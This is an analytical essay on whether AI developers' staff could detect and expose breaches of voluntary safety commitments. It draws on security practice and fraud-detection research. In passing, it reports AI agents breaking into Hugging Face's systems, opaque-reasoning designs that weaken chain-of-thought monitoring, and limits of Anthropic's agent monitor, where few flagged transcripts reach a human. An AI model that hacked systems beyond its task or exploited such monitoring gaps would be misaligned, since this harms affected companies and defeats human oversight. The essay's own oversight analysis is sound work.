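# Employees and whistleblowers as a check on AI developers' compliance with shared commitments

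## Which commitments do AI developers share, and why would staff know if one were broken?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023 they have made a series of shared commitments, which are safety promises that several developers have made jointly or in matching terms, whether or not any law enforces them. For example, developers have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. Most of this work happens out of public view, so a developer's own staff are often the first to know when it breaks a promise. A worker who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, and a developer tempted to break a promise has to consider the chance that one will come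 forward. How seriously it needs to take that chance depends partly on what the developers promised.

### The promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and the White House (2024) added Apple the following July. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text, commits the companies to "red-team" their models (attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), publish reports on what new models can do, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any already released, and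 reports are due only on public releases. The companies intend all the commitments to lapse once regulation covers the same issues. The text includes no penalties and does not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including all five American developers named above, Microsoft, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could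 not keep the risks below those thresholds.

That is the strongest promise any of them has made, and it depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, each company sets its own thresholds, taking input from governments "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold details if publishing them would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. There is again no sanction for breaking the promise.

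In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement was a voluntary collaboration with the companies. PPC Land (2026) reported that the signed order allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

The next round of promises followed an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable systems so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, members of an outside body with access close to an employee's.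 Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that "we will do the same" (full post in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out, offered no specific policy. Two companies had therefore promised to admit evaluators, but nobody had committed to a specific rate of slowdown.

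On 29 September, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), and it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing (Business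 Standard, *US AI accord*).

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Evaluator pledge, 12 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No (Musk endorsed pacing) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No (its chief executive attended) |
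| Zhipu.ai | No | Yes | No | No |

Developers have since put some of this into practice. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had pledged. He observed that OpenAI had presented the agreements as honouring the accord and had not mentioned the September pledge. On 30 November Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

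The same essay announced steps that Anthropic is taking alone and that no rival has to match. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January 2027. The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which staff may not use that model for research on making its successors more capable.

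### Why each developer watches the others

Precautions take time, and AI developers compete on speed. Suppose two developers have each promised to delay a training run until their security is better. If both wait, neither falls behind. If one waits while the other secretly goes ahead, the one that waits falls behind in customers and investment, and a model still gets built without the better security. A breach is any conduct that breaks a shared commitment, and economists would call a secret breach made to gain on rivals "defection". Each developer may therefore hold back only as long as it believes the others are holding back too.

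Even a short delay can affect a developer's competitive position. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google had never promised to slow down, so these releases broke no commitment, but they may discourage other companies from delaying.

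The value of good information depends on what the developers want. If each would gladly slow down once sure of the rest, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and they lack reliable information about one another. If each does better by racing whatever its rivals do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if a developer is penalized when a breach comes out. Public statements fit the assurance game. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop.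 Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company money. He also maintains that competition can improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is proposing a slowdown while running the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and does not think such a company should be in charge of its own restraint.

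Competition law makes it difficult for rival developers to bind one another by contract. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat antitrust exposure as a risk companies must actively manage. For now, developers have only promises and whatever they can find out about one another.

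### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can detect a broken commitment when it has effects outside the company. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to some months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute was waiting for that access, so it would almost certainly have noticed. Hugging Face, similarly, could report the attack on its own systems. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three write as advocates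 for AI whistleblowers, so their reading of OpenAI's motives deserves some discount.

Much of what the developers promised leaves no such evidence. A company can finish a model and use it for its own research for months without releasing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Musk's remark in September that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The reports of 2023 and the federal review of 2026 are both tied to release, so neither covers a model used only internally. One complaint on Calvin's list is that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a supplement to its main safety policy, commits the company to nothing on internal use.

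Skipped tests are just as hard to spot, because a published safety report shows the tests a company ran, and a reader cannot tell how many it dropped. If an engineer switches off the monitoring on a training run to save time, the finished model may look the same to a customer. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists facts that companies could give the public or trusted partners before a large training run: the start and end dates, the computing power, a description of the data, and the expected level of capability. Outsiders do not have these facts unless the company volunteers them.

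Staff would see evidence of a broken commitment in their ordinary work. For example, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety research, so a team could start capability work on day nine and label it safety work. Nobody outside would know, but the people who submitted the computing jobs would, and so, probably, would colleagues waiting for the same machines. Amodei makes a similar argument for embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he writes that evaluators with an employee's access can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

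Some of the commitments are sound precautions against theft but also reduce the number of employees who could witness a violation. The signatories of 2023 promised to restrict access to model weights to those whose jobs require it and to run programmes that detect insider threats. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive training to run on computing clusters that few people can access.

### Six ways for knowledge to get out

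A worker who learns of a breach can tell a manager or the board. The six companies behind the accord have promised an internal checking team and a board committee, so in principle someone is responsible for hearing such reports. But the manager who receives the report may have ordered the breach.

A worker who thinks a commitment has been broken can tell an outside evaluator, who knows the systems and can test the claim. This channel is new and contested. Two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. The company says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

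No agency enforces any of the commitments in the table, so a regulator who receives a report can act only where a statute covers the same conduct. A few laws do now protect staff who report, though.

Staff can go to the press without involving an official. Journalists may receive either an account of a breach or a leak, which is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whether or not it shows wrongdoing. For instance, the Anthropic draft of an AI bill that leaked in 2026 was a policy proposal.

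Some workers resign in public, as Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, did in September 2026 with a post on X calling for a pause in AI development before "superhuman" systems escape their makers' control.

Others move to a rival and say nothing publicly. They know how their old employer tests its models and which lapses it tolerates, although their duties of confidentiality limit what they may pass on. Of the six routes, this is the only one that leads directly to a developer whose own restraint depends on whether the old employer keeps its commitments.

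### Warnings and evidence

In his post, Coxon warned that the technology was heading somewhere dangerous, which could be true even if every developer had kept its promises. Evidence of a breach is narrower, linking a particular act to a particular promise in enough detail for someone else to check. For example, it might show that a company began using a model internally on a certain date without having run the test that its own framework required.

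A warning affects rivals differently from evidence of a breach. It may persuade people that the whole industry should slow down, but it gives a competitor no reason to think that another company is cheating. Companies can also turn a warning to their advantage. According to ABC News, the AI companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to advertise their own safety work and pose as the cautious leaders of the market. They would find it harder to respond that way to an employee with dates and logs of a breach.

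Such evidence is difficult to assemble, partly because the promises are loose. Someone who sees a test skipped has to know whether the company's framework required that test and whether the company had since revised the framework, as the Seoul text allows. The date also matters. The signatories of the accord said that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text explicitly forbids this, so the same incident might break a shared commitment in October 2026 but not in July. Mowshowitz's dispute with OpenAI over its evaluators did not require an insider, because the terms were public and the disagreement was about what "employee-like access" means.

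Promises are easiest to test when they include a number or a date. The clearest examples so far are the 14-day wait and the January start, which only Anthropic has promised. An employee who saw a forbidden job begin on day nine of the wait would have solid evidence that Anthropic had broken its own promise, but not that it had broken a commitment shared with other developers.

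## How much can one employee see?

Employees can report only what they have seen, and AI developers deliberately limit what they see to prevent theft and leaks. The main method is compartmentalization, which means giving each worker access only to the information their task requires. For example, someone who adapts a model for customer service doesn't need to know how the company trained it, so the company can withhold the training code.

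### Why developers divide up information

Model weights are the most obvious target for a thief, who would get a finished model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would let an attacker abuse them almost without restraint. It advised developers to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programmes against insider threats.

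Training techniques are harder to protect than weights, because a technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned a good technique could therefore save a lot of money. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so the RAND team treats compartmentalization as the main defence.

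OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. SiliconANGLE (2025) described stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy called "information tenting" that restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms or discuss projects in shared spaces. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that the company introduced biometric access controls and kept some internal systems offline. All three accounts summarise the same Financial Times article, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, so they count as one source.

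Later reporting is consistent with it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the designs of OpenAI's models as among its most closely guarded secrets, and a suspected leak about them led to the three dismissals of September 2026. Anthropic withholds its model architectures even from the outside evaluators it gives employee-like access. The 2023 promise to restrict access to weights also covers Google.

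These barriers sometimes fail. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, and that the company never did.

### What a curious colleague could find out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security and illustrate them with the example of a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team at her company has found a much cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

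At level 1, which is ordinary corporate security, she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. At level 2, staff share sensitive work only with those who need it, so her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, each team has a codename and its own confidentiality agreement. The summary travels through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify her if the copy turned up elsewhere. At level 5, she does not know who works on the other team.

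The levels describe what a company would need to resist increasingly capable spies. RAND's team thinks most frontier developers may already have the lower-level measures. Companies probably mix the levels, since OpenAI's biometric controls and offline systems resemble measures that first appear at level 4.

Suppose Dr. Chen suspects that the other team started a training run during a promised pause. At level 1 she could look up the date herself. At level 2 she would have to ask her manager for information that her job does not require. At level 3 her questions would leave a record, and the monitoring system is designed to flag requests for material from several teams as possible spying. Level 4 also includes "canary traps", which are false documents planted to catch leakers. If she gave one to a journalist, she would reveal herself as the source and her accusation would be wrong.

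### Who would witness a breach?

The number of witnesses depends heavily on the kind of breach. The table below gives the author's estimates for an imaginary developer with a few thousand staff and security at about level 2 or 3. No company has supplied or confirmed these numbers.

| Breach | Who would see some of it | How many people (author's estimates) | Would they recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
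| Hidden large training run | Staff who schedule computing jobs, run data centres, prepare data or train the model | 50–200 see something; 10–30 know the run's size and purpose | Only if they also know what the company promised |
| Skipped or altered safety test | The testing team and those who approve the safety report | 5–20 | Probably, if someone skipped it; less often, if someone altered it |
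| Undisclosed internal deployment | Everyone who uses the model at work | 100–2,000 use it; 5–20 know what the company told outsiders | Rarely, because new internal models are routine |
| Safeguard switched off | Engineers who maintain the safeguard or are on call | 2–10 | Sometimes, though it may look like a repair |
| Model design that makes reasoning harder to monitor | Researchers who design and train the model | 20–50 | They would see the risk, but may have no commitment to compare it with |

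A breach involving internal deployment has by far the most witnesses, but it is probably the hardest for them to recognise. A thousand engineers might start using a new model with no reason to ask whether the testing team had finished evaluating it, or whether the company had told a government institute that it existed.

Safety testers, by contrast, are few but know the rules. If a manager cancelled a required test, several of them would probably understand what had happened. An altered test is easier to miss. Suppose the company's method gives a model ten attempts at each dangerous task, and someone cuts this to one to save time. The model's score falls, the report lists the test as complete, and a tester who notices the change might take it for an ordinary technical decision.

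Only two or three people might know that a safeguard has been switched off. Engineers disable monitoring software for good reasons, such as a fault that is blocking legitimate work, and the breach may be only that nobody turns it back on. The engineer who disabled it may be off duty by the time it should be back on.

One reported number gives a sense of scale for the last row. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that people can read to monitor them. In 2026 AI researchers discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, used an OpenAI Slack channel of two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, to share a proposal to avoid such designs. The channel's size shows how many people could join the discussion, but the number who knew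 the details of any particular design may have been quite different.

Those staff were unusually well placed to understand the problem, because Balesni and his two dismissed colleagues had all worked on a 2025 paper about the value of readable reasoning. But OpenAI's research leaders say that keeping reasoning readable "requires an industrywide commitment", which suggests that developers have not yet made one. A researcher who objected to an opaque design could therefore warn about the risk but could not show that the company had broken a promise.

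### Why nobody may hold the proof

To prove that a company had secretly started a large training run, a whistleblower would need to know how much computing power it used, when it began, what it was for and what the company had promised. At a compartmentalized company, different people may know each of these facts. The employee who schedules computing jobs sees a codenamed job occupy thousands of chips for six weeks. A data engineer knows that someone requested an unusually large dataset, and a researcher on another project knows that her own job is delayed. The policy staff know the wording of the promise but may never have heard the codename.

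Each of these fragments has an innocent explanation. The chips could be serving customers or running many small experiments at once. A scheduler with doubts may reasonably assume that somebody who knows more approved the job. He also does not know which colleagues have the rest of the information, and at level 3 or above he cannot look for them without attracting the security team's attention.

The people who can see all of a developer's work are mostly senior managers, who may have ordered the breach. Security staff see some of it, because they can track the flow of information between teams. Their logs might show that a team called ALPINE received a very large dataset on 3 November, but not what ALPINE does.

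Investigators often build a case from fragments like these, so a breach can come to light even if no one employee saw all of it. But someone has to suspect a breach first and then take the time to collect the fragments, so a developer considering one would have less to fear from two hundred people who each saw something that looked harmless than from five who understood the breach.

### Fewer people on each project

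Automation may reduce the number of witnesses further. When ten engineers build a system together, all ten know roughly what it does, but if AI agents do most of the building and one engineer supervises, there may be only one human witness.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). "Leads" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

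The figures need some caution because Anthropic measured itself, using a prototype index built from internal records such as Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). The evaluation organisation METR noted that Anthropic's earlier account of the risks from automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Anthropic also says that no area it measured is fully autonomous.

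More importantly, the index measures shares of work, not numbers of people. If one researcher used to do a task alone and now supervises Claude doing it, the number of witnesses has not changed. That number falls only where agents replace several people on the same project. The 26% figure therefore shows that the conditions for fewer witnesses exist, but not how many witnesses have been lost.

A supervisor may also see less of the work than someone who did it by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. If review time has not grown to match, each change gets much less attention, and a line that disables a safeguard is more likely to get through unread.

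However, agents leave better records than people do. Anthropic says that every action by agents on this platform passes through an automated monitor, and that it analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. A log showing who instructed an agent to start a forbidden run, and when, would be much stronger evidence than an engineer's memory.

Very few people see those logs, though. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. Anthropic built the monitoring to catch threats from the agents, so it might not flag an agent that faithfully carried out a manager's improper instruction.

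AI tools could also occasionally let an employee see more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted material to staff without clearance. A security team would have to treat this as a leak, but it could help an employee check a suspicion.

### Security against disclosure

It is hard to hinder spies without also hindering whistleblowers, because both want information outside their own job, may copy documents, and talk to outsiders in private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the ways secrets leak, and the experts they consulted agreed that insiders are one of the main risks. A security programme built on that advice will tend to treat an unusually curious employee as a threat.

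The security is also worth having, because a thief who stole a model's weights would have made no safety promises. Someone who wants developers to slow down could therefore reasonably accept fewer potential whistleblowers for better protection against theft. Security and whistleblowing conflict most over model design, where the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

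But a company can have good security without silencing its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their level 2 measures, alongside encryption and staff training. Their whistleblower measures cover security concerns, including abuses by insiders. A company would have to extend them to broken safety commitments, which would add little burden and would not require it to show anyone an extra document.

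The other reply is to give a few people wide access and keep everyone else's narrow. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors if published, so a small group of outsiders sees it and publishes conclusions instead. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

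Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used that comparison to criticize Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them, while six people could spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the amount of reading. The group would be more useful if employees told it about the parts of the work they each see, because an evaluator could then compare the accounts of the scheduler, the data engineer and the tester. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would make this easier.

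Wide access becomes harder to justify as security tightens. At security level 2 or 3, six trusted people who can ask questions across the company add a modest risk. At level 5, nobody working on one of the most sensitive projects may have access to another, so that no one person recruited by a foreign government can give it everything. A company that adopted that rule in full would have to exempt its evaluators or leave its own managers as the only people able to see across projects.

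## How often do employees bring corporate wrongdoing to light?

Nobody has compiled a record of broken AI commitments, so there is no direct way to measure how often a developer's employees would expose one. The closest thing researchers have counted is corporate fraud. Employees expose more large frauds than auditors or the press do, but they account for fewer than one in five of the large frauds exposed by staff or outsiders. Most large frauds probably never come to light.

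### Who exposes large frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) uses lawsuits that shareholders filed against large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news sinks a big company's share price, so these lawsuits should cover most important frauds. The paper excludes suits that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other weak ones, which leaves 216 frauds. These are only alleged frauds because the companies settled before any verdict, usually without admitting anything.

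For each case, the team read about 800 news articles to identify who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins is famous for blowing the whistle at the energy company Enron, but the team credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal.

In about 30% of the cases, the company itself disclosed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees were the first to expose it in 17% of the other 152 cases. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while the media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that polices such fraud, exposed 7%. Giving more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines raises the media's share to almost a quarter,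 probably because journalists have more to gain from a big story.

Money seems to motivate employees to expose fraud as well. They exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. American healthcare companies earn much of their revenue from the government, and a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The gap could also arise because healthcare is heavily regulated, or because its companies might have flatter hierarchies that let staff see more, but it remained when the analysis controlled for both.

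Few employees could expect such a reward. Well over a third concealed their identity. Of those whose names came out, 82% said they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That is only about 14 people, but they had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so the typical witness may expect worse consequences.

The study probably understates how often employees bring wrongdoing to light. If an accountant tips off a reporter and the article does not mention her, Dyck and colleagues credit the media with the case. They acknowledge this bias, but nobody knows how large it is.

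### How much fraud nobody catches

All 216 of those frauds eventually came out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds never come out. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, short sellers and the new auditors all had reason to search those clients' books for fraud.

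Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients would then be the true rate of fraud, and a simple ratio would give the share that comes out in normal times:

share of frauds caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

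The team counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The published figures imply that auditors helped uncover 7 frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.6%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.29. Three broader measures of misconduct gave ratios of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.52. The team estimates that about a third of frauds are caught (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) and concludes that about one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year.

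Both assumptions could be wrong. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the ratio would make detection look worse than it is. The team compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the scandal and found no sign of this. The gap in detected fraud also disappeared in 2004–2006, once the extra scrutiny had presumably faded. The scrutiny surely missed some of the Andersen clients' frauds, which means the true share caught is even lower than a third.

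A more serious weakness is the small number of cases. If six frauds had been exposed among the Andersen clients instead of seven, the ratio would have been 0.34 instead of 0.29. The estimates have also changed. A draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the share of frauds caught at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. The figure of one company in ten depends on applying the one-third ratio, which comes from accounting problems, to shareholder lawsuits. The lawsuits' own ratio of 0.47 would give about 7%. It is reasonable to believe that most large frauds go uncaught, but not to rely heavily on any particular percentage.

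### Theft inside organisations

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Most involve someone stealing from an employer, and the median loss was $104,000.

Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers sent almost a third. People who reported without using a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%). After the initial report, the organisation's management learned of the fraud in 64% of cases, the police or other law enforcement in 27%, and the media in 1%.

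The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third came out within six months, but 5% ran for more than five years. Schemes by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Frauds at organisations with a formal reporting channel lasted a median of 11 months, against 17 elsewhere, though organisations that set up hotlines probably have other good controls too.

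The main weakness of these figures is that they come only from cases the association's members chose to submit, so they probably leave out thefts that managers settled without calling in an examiner.

### What witnesses do

Surveys of workers start with people who witnessed misconduct rather than with cases that were exposed. In Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), half of the employees who had witnessed misconduct had not reported it. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, had 1.2 million responses from 98 companies. These companies were willing to ask their staff about ethics, so reporting rates elsewhere could well be lower.

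According to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half do so when they see it, mainly because they fear retaliation. That fear has some basis. In a global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research organisation, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation (ECI, 2023).

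Other surveys give very different rates. An older one, summarised in PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, found that 82% of Indian workers who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 37% of Russians. The consultancy LRN, in results published by adobo magazine, put the rate at 93% in companies with strong ethical cultures and 63% in those with weak ones. Some of this variation is real, and some probably comes from the questions, since "misconduct" can mean anything from a false expenses claim to bribery. People may also be reluctant to admit that they kept quiet.

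Seniority does not seem to make people more willing to report misconduct. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, 43% of board members said that in the previous two years they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may see more to be concerned about, but they are also among the few people with a view of the whole company.

### Why the figures disagree

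The share of fraud that employees expose depends on which frauds go into the total.

| Frauds in the total | Share that employees brought to light |
|---|---|
| Cases that certified examiners investigated, 2024–2025 | About 24% (43% × 55%) |
| Large securities frauds that someone other than the company exposed, 1996–2004 | 17% |
| The same, plus those the company revealed itself | About 12% |
| All large securities frauds, including the estimated two-thirds that nobody catches | About 4% |

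The last figure is a rough calculation that combines two studies with different samples.

The 24% and 17% figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of fraud. Managers usually want to know if a clerk is stealing, since the company is the victim. But managers are often responsible when a company misleads its investors, so an employee who reports that fraud to them may be warning the culprits.

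The studies also define exposure differently. ACFE counts any tip that led to the discovery, including a private report to a supervisor, whereas Dyck and colleagues count only the event that first made the matter public. Their figures would not include an accountant who warned her boss about fake sales a year before a newspaper exposed them.

Surveys count witnesses rather than cases, so even if half of witnesses stay silent, more than half of cases may be reported. If five people witness a fraud and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97%. Real witnesses do not decide independently, because they often fear the same manager and may each expect somebody else to speak. Even so, many frauds that never became public were probably reported to someone inside the company.

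All counts of exposed fraud have a selection problem because they leave out undetected cases. Those cases probably had fewer or more frightened witnesses, so the counts exaggerate how often employees succeed in exposing fraud. The counts also leave out frauds that ended early because an employee spoke up and the company fixed the problem, which makes employees look less effective than they are. Nobody can tell from the exposed cases alone which effect is larger.

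The 12-month median duration has the same flaw, because it covers only detected schemes. It leaves out schemes that are still running and those the thief stopped before being caught.

### What carries over to AI commitments

The finding about employees' access to information applies best to AI developers. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of employees' success in exposing fraud to learning about it through their normal work, while a short seller has to go looking. Safety testers and the engineers who run training jobs are in the same position as those employees. They would probably also suffer similar personal consequences for speaking up.

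A company that breaks a safety commitment does so for its own benefit, so securities fraud is a better comparison than theft. The 24% figure and the finding that witnesses tend to go to their supervisors are therefore poor guides to such breaches. A breach would often begin with a decision by senior people, and the 23-month median for schemes by owners and executives suggests that it could last a long time.

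Fraud is illegal, and most people recognise a fake invoice as wrong without reading a policy, whereas an AI developer that skips a test breaches a commitment only if it promised to run that test. Regulators also have a reason to investigate fraud, and lawyers have a reason to sue over it, but they usually have no such reason when a company breaks a voluntary promise. Because the broken promise doesn't cost the government money, the government also has no recovered funds from which to pay a whistleblower a reward.

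Second, fraud has victims who can complain, such as customers and suppliers who notice false bills and investors who notice losses. But a skipped safety test may harm nobody unless the model later causes an accident. Rivals who gave something up to keep the same promise have the clearest grievance, though they usually cannot see that the test was skipped.

Third, a company that invents profits leaves a gap in its accounts. It has to find the missing cash or invent more profits the next year, and the gap may grow until a crisis or a new chief executive exposes it. Skipping a test creates no such gap, and once the company has replaced the model, there may be no reason for anyone to look at the old test records again.

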